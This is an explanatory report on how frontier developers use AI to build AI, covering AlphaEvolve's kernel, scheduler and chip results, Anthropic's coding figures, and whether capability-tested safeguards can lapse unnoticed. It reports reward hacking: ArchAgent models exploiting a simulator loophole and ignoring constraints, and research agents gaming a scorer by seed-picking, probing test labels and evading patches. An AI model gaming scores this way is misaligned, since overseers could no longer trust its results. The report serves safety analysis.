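# AI contributions to AI training and infrastructure, and whether safeguards built on fixed capability still hold

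## How frontier models are built, tested and safeguarded

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, now use them to write training code, speed up the low-level programs that training relies on, and carry out experiments. They also test new models for dangerous abilities and choose protections based on the results. But each result covers only one model at one point in time. If AI help brings the next gain in ability sooner than the developer planned for, the protections may no longer be enough, and this might go unnoticed until the next test.

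### From raw data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, release, and monitoring with updates. In practice the stages overlap.

Developers begin by gathering text, code and images from across the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. Much of this sorting used to need human judgement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with staff of frontier companies, reports that language models now make such judgements on a massive scale, both to filter training data and to grade solutions to problems.

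In the next stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. A model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

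A run of this size depends on layers of software, including kernels and schedulers. A kernel is a small, heavily used program that performs one mathematical operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A scheduler decides which computing job runs on which machine in a data centre. AI is well suited to improving both because engineers can measure exactly whether a rewritten version gives the same answers in less time. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, has worked on kernels, a scheduler and chip designs. A change that makes a 90-day run 1% faster saves nearly a day on every chip in the cluster. Amdahl's law limits the saving from any one change to the share of running time it affects. If a kernel accounts for a tenth of the running time, even an infinitely fast replacement saves no more than that tenth.

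Clusters also break down, and models now help repair them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and the company's model Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting.

In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, so the reward needs no human grader. This kind of training does need many practice tasks with automatic scoring, which developers call environments. At a workshop held by Toner and colleagues, one company employee said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments, far more than he could have made by himself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes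 that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A developer can therefore raise a model's ability considerably without starting a new pre-training run, which is relevant to safety testing.

Developers then combine the model with other software. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let a model plan and act over many steps. A serving system distributes users' requests across chips. After release, developers continue to change the software, and they also change the model's weights through further fine-tuning.

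Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often begin using models this way before public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of public products, meaning that a model used inside the company today influences which models the public will see later, and when.

The work at all these stages divides roughly into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, keep experiments running and fix faults. Researchers form hypotheses, decide which experiments should get computing time and interpret the results. AI assistance is most advanced in engineering. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals.

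### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, to learn whether it could cause a given harm. For example, testers might direct a model to break into practice networks and count its successes to judge whether it could help hackers. They run the test on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in training. If training continues, later checkpoints may have abilities the tested one lacked.

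The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may have it too and look harmless only because the testers did not find the right approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accordingly concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

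Tests can also overstate how well a system will perform in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the common finding that systems do better in controlled tests than in real work, where tasks are messier. Some problems don't appear in tests at all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new types of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen.

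How a developer responds to a test result depends on its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it has said that stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold. At the Critical threshold, the same requirement also applies during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The company changed how it handled Astra even though it had not established that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on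 stronger monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, restrict who has access, isolate models from the internet during tests, and monitor how people use them after release. Most developers combine several of these safeguards so that if one fails, another may still hold, a strategy that the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Whether a model needs a safeguard is a separate question from whether the safeguard works, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses Capabilities Reports to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and Safeguards Reports to cover how protections are designed and checked.

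The safety margin is the distance between a model's measured capability and the relevant threshold. A developer may rely on this margin in a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safeguard is static if its adequacy depends on a capability measured at one time and the developer does not recheck it until a set date or event. A filter can be a static safeguard, and so can a decision to leave out a protection because the model scored low.

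### Three meanings of "AI improves itself"

Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, is a process in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human work. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the vocabulary from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", to Jack Clark of Anthropic, who distinguished two versions in 2026. In Clark's "maximalist" version, an AI system designs its own successor autonomously. In his "prosaic" version, laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. Companies have not settled on a definition either. Some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve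 autonomously?* The looser phrase "AI improves itself" covers at least three activities, which differ in what changes and in how a tester could notice the change.

The most literal form is self-editing, in which a model changes its own weights. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, tried this with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. In every round, the model answered each of 500 mathematics problems four times, inspected its right and wrong answers and its internal activity, and wrote programs that generated small changes to its weights. Eight sessions produced one candidate each. The researchers scored every candidate on 500 hidden problems and merged the best one into the model if it beat the current version. The changed model then did the editing in the next round. After five rounds, accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems had risen from 76.30% to 77.75%.

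This is a real but modest instance of self-editing. The gain corresponds to about seven problems in 500, the fifth round added nothing on the hidden set, and the experimenters' instructions had suggested a typical way to construct an edit. The experiment is unusual because the model itself wrote the changes to its weights, which a standard training algorithm would normally calculate. In much of the related research, a model supplies data or rewards and an ordinary training algorithm then updates its weights.

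A model can also improve the tools, data or methods that go into its successor. Its contribution then appears in the successor, perhaps months later, while the model itself stays unchanged. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that improvement in automated research "compounds across systems, not within one". This need not involve a dramatic break with past practice. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

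The remaining activity is work on the software around a model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates changes to the model from changes to its scaffold, such as new prompts, memory or tools. Models can also help improve the system that serves them. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to find uneven loads in the traffic to its models and to test new ways of routing requests, and the resulting improvements greatly reduced the cost of serving. OpenAI also had the model optimise the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into a prediction of what comes next. This work can make a model cheaper to run without improving its answers, but it still matters for development because a company that serves its models more cheaply can run more copies on the same chips, including copies that do research.

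Scaffold changes are a particular difficulty for testers because they can make a system more capable without changing its weights. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a self-improving system as frozen weights plus changeable code, and warns that frozen weights are not sufficient evidence that the range of what the system can reach is fixed. The paper assumes that the weights set an ultimate ceiling, but a test with one scaffold does not show how far below that ceiling the result lies.

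The cases companies have documented from their own development work mostly concern tools for a successor, or the scaffold and serving system around a model. Self-editing of the kind Zhang and Li studied has so far appeared only in research papers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The second finding covers only disclosed systems, and, as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders can observe practice inside the leading laboratories only through what those laboratories publish.

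### The argument

The worry about static safeguards can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI does part of the work of building its successors.
2. That work makes capability grow faster than it would without AI help.
3. The gains feed further gains, because better models do more of the work on the next ones, or do it better.
4. Some safeguards rely on one capability measurement until the next.
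5. The safety margins of those safeguards do not cover the growth that can occur in between.

Therefore such safeguards can lapse unnoticed.

The automation share is the fraction of development work that AI performs, at a stated level of human involvement. Acceleration is how much faster development goes than it would without AI. A high automation share does not guarantee much acceleration because, as Amdahl's law describes, the parts of the work that are not sped up limit the overall gain. At Anthropic, for example, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much of the code. Toner and colleagues found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau.

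The third premise is stronger still, because it requires a feedback loop. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it further. They name four frictions: new ideas become harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes take time. The last resembles what Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. Laboratories can use software improvements almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years.

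The fourth premise concerns developers' habits, and their published commitments can be quite loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for specifying how often it tests. The company had written that it typically repeats evaluations as a model "nears or completes training", but did not specify an interval in time or computing power.

The fifth premise compares how long a model will take to reach a threshold with how often the developer tests it. Suppose that a model scores 40 on a test, the threshold is 60, and scores rise by 4 points a month. The model will reach the threshold in five months, so testing every four months is enough. If AI help doubles the rate, the model will get there in two and a half months, and the same schedule becomes inadequate. Had the model scored 20, the schedule would still be adequate after the doubling, because the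 model would take five months to reach the threshold.

The conclusion depends on some premises more than others. It can hold without the feedback loop, because a single lasting speed-up could exhaust a margin even if no gain ever led to another. It can hold even without acceleration if ordinary progress already outpaces the testing schedule. The premises about measurement and margins are harder to drop, as is the assumption, implied by the word "unnoticed", that nothing the developer monitors between tests would reveal the growth.

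## AlphaEvolve's changes to Google's kernels, scheduler and chips

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind. It repeatedly calls language models to rewrite a piece of code, scores every version automatically, and builds on the versions that do well. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the method and its use on Google's scheduler, two kernels and a chip circuit. The language models' weights stay fixed during a run. Only the code changes, and some of that code now helps train Gemini, the model family AlphaEvolve runs on. This supports the first premise of the argument, that AI does part of the work of building its successors, and there are enough numbers to estimate how much that part contributed.

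### How the search works

To set up an AlphaEvolve run, an engineer writes an evaluator, a function that takes a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The engineer also supplies a starting program, which must run but can be crude, and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the code stays fixed and connects those blocks to the evaluator. The engineer can also add background material, such as equations or research papers.

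AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a program from a database to serve as the parent, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and some instructions.
2. A language model proposes a change. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model that produced many proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, a more capable one that contributed occasional better ideas. A proposal is usually a list of edits, each with the lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
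3. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent and runs the resulting program through the evaluator.
4. The new program goes into the database with its scores, where it can become a parent in turn.

If AlphaEvolve always picked the top-scoring program as the parent, it could get stuck making small changes to one design. Its database therefore draws on two older techniques. Island models let several populations of programs develop separately, and MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind even when another kind scores higher. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features that distinguish the kinds.

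Novikov and colleagues removed AlphaEvolve's components one at a time on two mathematical problems to see which mattered. Results got worse when the system kept returning to the starting program instead of building on earlier successes, and when the prompts lacked background on the problem. They also got worse when a single small model replaced the mixture of models, though this was tested on only one of the problems. A better Gemini should therefore make AlphaEvolve better, and the argument's third premise, that gains feed further gains, requires this kind of link.

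### Why it needs automatic scoring

A run uses thousands of model outputs, many of them wrong. The evaluator filters out the failures, so no one has to read them. It can save computing time by trying each program on small, easy tests first and moving only the promising ones to harder tests. Even so, testing a single candidate can take around 100 hours of computing.

Novikov and colleagues say the system's main limitation is this dependence on an automated evaluator, which rules out tasks that require manual experiments. Kernels are easy to test automatically, but choosing a laboratory's research direction produces no comparable score, at least not within hours. AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to quantify, such as simplicity, but its developers had not optimised it for using language models to evaluate ideas.

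An automatic score can also reward the wrong thing. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design cache replacement policies, the rules that determine which data a processor drops when its small, fast memory is full. ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator, scored the designs. The prompt required designs that engineers could build in hardware and that stayed within a strict storage limit, but the models sometimes ignored both instructions. The search also exploited a loophole in the simulator, which was written for human users acting in good faith. In response, the researchers penalised long programs and checked the final designs by hand.

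Scoring can be slow as well. One single-core simulation could take more than 12 hours, and multi-core simulations often took two to four days. Gupta and colleagues therefore scored candidates on short simulations and reran the best ones at full length, where some of the gains did not hold up. In work like this, a model that wrote code faster would save little time, because most of the wait is for evaluation.

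### Four results at Google

People chose all four targets in Google's infrastructure and set up the tests.

The first was Borg, the scheduler for Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are still free, and those processors then sit idle because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg already used to rank the machines on which a waiting job could run. The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres with historical snapshots of jobs and capacity. The rule that emerged is only a few lines long. Let c be the job's processor demand divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The machine's score is then

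−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours machines with higher scores. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and they reach that minimum when c equals m. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would take equal shares of the free processors and the free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, because the job would take half of its processors but only an eighth of its memory, leaving a lopsided remainder.

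Google's engineers tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the old rule, so they rolled it out to all of Google's data centres. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator: on average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. The risk was small because Borg determines which machines can run a job, and the rule only ranks them. The team also considered a rule learned by deep reinforcement learning, but the short formula performed better and engineers could read and debug it. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the formula had been in production for over a year by May 2025. The 0.7% applies to everything Google runs, so only some of the recovered capacity goes to AI development.

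The result closest to model training concerns a kernel that multiplies matrices, the tables of numbers that store a model's weights and activity. The kernel splits each multiplication into tiles, and a good tile size balances the time spent on arithmetic against the time spent moving data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations that run alongside. Engineers chose it either by rerunning an automatic search for every new shape, which interrupted research, or by writing a general rule by hand, which took a long time and required deep knowledge of the hardware.

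AlphaEvolve searched for a better general rule, and its evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The team collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, gave half of them to the search, and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on new shapes. A tiling rule changes how the kernel divides its work but not the mathematical operation it performs, so the search could not make the kernel incorrect. The new rule, which Google put into production, made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had and reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues report that the automated search took days where engineers had needed several months, but the announcement gives the engineers' time as weeks, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

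The largest percentage gain was in FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words in a text to one another. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had generated and already optimised, and that engineers do not normally change by hand. The code was for a model that Google runs for users on graphics processors, so the gain applies to running a model, not training one. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 32% faster ("up to 32.5%" in Google DeepMind's announcement) and the steps before and after it 15% faster. It compared each edited version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Google did not report putting this code into production.

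The circuit change was the smallest of the four achievements. Engineers asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the area and power consumption of an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. It found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked the change, and Google integrated it into an upcoming TPU. But software used later in the design process independently caught the same inefficiency, so the chip would probably have got this improvement anyway, and the main benefit of using AlphaEvolve was finding it earlier.

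Every production figure here is Google's own. Google published the scheduling formula, but only Google can measure its effect across Google's data centres. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) repeat the figures of 0.7%, 23% and 1% in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, but both work for Google and their article offers no new measurements.

### Amdahl's law and the Gemini figures

Amdahl's law links the 23% gain in the kernel's speed to the 1% saving in training time, and so shows how much of Gemini's training the kernel took up. Let p be the share of training time that the kernel took before the change, and let s be the factor by which its speed increased. The rest of training takes as long as before, while the kernel's part shrinks from p to p/s. The fraction of training time saved is therefore

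p × (1 − 1/s).

If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel now takes 1/1.23, or about 81.3%, of its former time, a reduction of 18.7%. For that to cut total training time by 1%, the kernel's original share of training time, p, must have been 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore save only about 5.3%, or just under five days of a 90-day training run.

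This is a rough estimate. If Google meant that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, its share of training was about 4.3%. Rounding matters more, since a true saving of 0.5% would put the share at 2.7% and one of 1.5% would put it at 8%. The formula also assumes that nothing else runs at the same time as the kernel, but real chips can overlap some work. None of these adjustments would make the kernel a large part of training.

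Engineers can move on to other kernels, but to save 10% of training time with 23% speedups, they would have to speed up code that accounts for more than half of that time. Improving the same kernel again saves less each time. After the first speedup, the kernel takes about 4.4% of the shorter run, so a second 23% speedup would save only about 0.8%.

Novikov and colleagues are similarly restrained about Gemini's use in improving its own training. They call the gains "moderate" and estimate that each round of feedback into a better AlphaEvolve takes months. They suggest strengthening the loop by training the next generation of base models to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help, though this was still a proposal in May 2025. Such training could make Gemini more capable, rather than only cheaper to train as a better tiling rule does, and a more capable Gemini would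 probably improve AlphaEvolve too.

### What Google reported in 2026

A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure and reported that chip designers regularly used it to optimise the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, said that the company had built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs, which he called counterintuitive yet efficient, into the new chips. Google DeepMind did not say how much area, power or time the design saved, nor did it give a new figure for Gemini's training time. The evidence since 2025 therefore shows wider use, but not whether the direct reduction in Gemini's training time has grown beyond 1%.

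Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve improved the rules for reorganising stored data in Spanner, Google's database system, which reduced the amount of data physically written per request by 20%. It reported that insights from AlphaEvolve's work on compilers reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. AI developers benefit from such savings only indirectly. The report also mentions safety mitigations for frontier models among AlphaEvolve's uses.

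Some Google customers reported much larger gains than Google did for Gemini. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Gemini may have gained less because Google's specialists had already tuned its training code heavily, but Google DeepMind gave too little detail about Klarna's original code to test this. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to an update to the article by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria.

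Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had found better cache replacement policies in two days, a task that had taken people months. This matches the work of Gupta and colleagues, whose best policy for Google's workloads raised the number of instructions a processor completes per cycle by 5.3% over the previous best policy. On an older set of benchmark programs that researchers had studied for years, 18 days of search produced a 0.9% gain. Both gains were measured in simulation, not on a finished chip. The team also gave AlphaEvolve a strong start by providing the source code of Mockingjay, the best human-designed policy.

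### What studies of similar systems find

Google has not published AlphaEvolve's code, so outside researchers mostly compare open-source imitations with its published results on mathematical problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether the evolutionary search was needed at all by trying two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best. The second showed the model some of its earlier working programs, chosen at random rather than by score, and asked for new ones. With a budget of $20 per problem, the second method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, on six of the nine problems. It matched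 or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

These findings are in tension with Google's own tests, in which removing evolution made the results worse. One problem in Google's tests partly explains the difference, because it was also the problem on which the simple methods did worst. The task is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both simple methods reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. Evolutionary search may well be worth using on some hard problems with a large budget, and add little on others.

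How people set up a problem can matter more than the search method. For one of the nine problems, a mathematical inequality, every method improved the best known bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Human experts design such formulations. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. When Google compares days of automated search with months of engineering, it may leave out much of this preparation.

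Evolutionary systems also waste effort. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, not including AlphaEvolve. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added to programs were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard optimisation method to adjust only their numerical settings. With 24 evaluations per program, this matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Much of the late progress on these problems was therefore fine-tuning that a simpler tool could have done.

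For programming contests, where the search used public scores, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the resulting programs on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their programs had improved on the public tests but not in general. Google tested the scheduler and the tiling rule on separate data, which guards against this failure and makes those two results more credible than a high score on the search's own data would be.

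*JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison for kernels, though it did not test AlphaEvolve. Several of the researchers worked at Google, so the study is not fully independent. It used Gemini 3 Flash to write kernels for 50 TPU tasks and compared them with code from Google's standard compiler. Kernels from the best search method were 1.36 times as fast as the compiler's on average. On the eight tasks that also had kernels handwritten by experts, the method reached 1.60 times the compiler's speed, and the experts reached 2.08 times.

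On plain matrix multiplication, however, every kernel, including the one experts had written, was slower than the compiler's version. This is consistent with AlphaEvolve's 23% gain because the two projects measured different things. Tschand and colleagues used a single large matrix shape on which the compiler already reached about 79% of the chip's peak speed. AlphaEvolve looked for a rule that would work across the many shapes Google's developers use, and its baseline was an older rule. The contrast suggests that the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the existing code leaves.

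A more capable model also produced faster kernels. On five of the 50 tasks, Tschand and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving both models the same documentation and number of attempts. With repeated error correction, the average speedup over the compiler rose from 1.59x to 3.82x. The sample is small, but the result fits Google's finding that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models. Across all 50 tasks, adding documentation raised the share of correct kernels from 5.8% to 37.3% without changing the model.

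## Training code and experiments done by AI

AlphaEvolve needs a program that scores every attempt, but the coding agents that AI companies now give their own staff do not. An engineer or researcher describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, writes code, runs it and reports back. The companies mostly report these agents' contributions as percentages or multiples, and figures that look alike often measure different things.

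### Code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, its coding agent.

This figure counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its attribution method has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, put the AI share of merged lines at about 50%. Its estimate came closer to 90% only if it included all code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts.

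Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The figure appears in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which does not define a contribution. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, a contribution could be a line, an edit or a whole set of edits, so the September figure may not be comparable with the series from May. The figure is based on internal records that no outsider has verified, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting a high number because it sells Claude Code.

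The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, the company reported more than 45 times the 2024 volume per engineer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Some of that jump may be due to the third-quarter figure being an average, which a few people running many agents can raise.

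Anthropic says the eightfold increase in output almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude's 80% share of the code should also be read with caution, because it can rise steeply without people writing any less code than before. If an engineer's output is eight times what it was in 2024 and up to 20% of it does not come from Claude, that remainder could be as much as 1.6 times everything the engineer produced in 2024.

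Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce large amounts of low-value code with little effort. One reader objected that engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they merge, and expected at least a fourfold gain. Both could be right about different code. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes, though useful, did not shorten any schedule by four years.

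Anthropic's staff do not fully agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many believe it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The company also tracks how often a Claude Code session succeeds without the user correcting the agent. The rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded, and a session could pass with a bug that the user had not yet noticed.

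Fixing the crashing training jobs mentioned earlier was one of these open-ended tasks. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one environment setting at a time until it isolated the debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Anthropic chose the example, so it doesn't show how Claude performs on the average task, but it shows an AI system repairing the process that trains AI systems, with a person supplying only the goal.

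Google's figures cover its new code in general, not specifically the code that trains Gemini. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, first said AI generated about 25% of that code, and later more than 30%. The share rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% by April 2026. Engineers approved the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In October, Pichai called the number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code Google's engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

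Sundar Pichai preferred to cite results from the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest Gemini model. Engineers submitted 30% more code changes, while rollbacks, which undo faulty changes, fell by a third. These measures are closer to useful output than the share of lines written by AI. But Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* cautions that a comparison before and after a launch does not establish how much of the difference came from AI, or whether it will last.

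### Speeding up a fixed piece of training code

Anthropic runs a more controlled test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing any of the original correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3x. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

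If the original code took an hour, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes, the human's 15 minutes, and Mythos Preview's a little over one minute. The human figure measures how long a person needs to reach a modest target, so it doesn't show how far an expert could get in several weeks. But every model had the same task and checks, so the rise in speedup from 3x to 52x is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of work.

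The 52-fold speedup does not show that Anthropic trains its frontier models 52 times faster, as the company itself says. As with AlphaEvolve's kernels, the size of the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and engineers have already removed much of the waste from frontier training code. For example, in the TPU tests by Tschand and colleagues, the standard compiler ran a large matrix multiplication at about 79% of the chip's peak speed, so no rewrite could have made that operation more than about 1.27 times as fast. Google's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is a better guide to what one successful optimisation saves on a mature system.

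Agents do well at similar tasks outside Anthropic. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several experiments in which agents beat skilled people at improving results on a fixed metric, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. They consider such tasks a narrow part of AI research because someone has already decided what counts as success.

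### A research problem with a score

A project at Anthropic gave agents more freedom but still scored their work. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

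(S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's score, S is the strong model's score after learning from that teacher, and C is the strong model's score after learning from correct answers. If W is 60 and C is 80, a method that brings S to 70 has recovered half the gap.

The models were small and openly available, with about half a billion and 4 billion weights. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments, and sharing code and findings on a common forum. They recovered 97% of the gap after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

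The contest favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in about 112 hours, and the agents had roughly seven times as long. The agents could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. But their time cost only about $22 an hour, and a company can run more agents far more easily than it can hire more researchers.

More seriously, the unlimited scoring let agents cheat. Some trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Others changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score moved, which revealed the correct label. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the cheating entries they found, but when they patched the environment,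 the agents found new ways around the rules. A strict limit of about ten submissions suppressed the cheating, but at any practical limit the agents rationed their attempts.

For this reason, the results on new data are more informative than the 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, which was still twice what the best human-tuned method recovered. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the strong model worse on coding.

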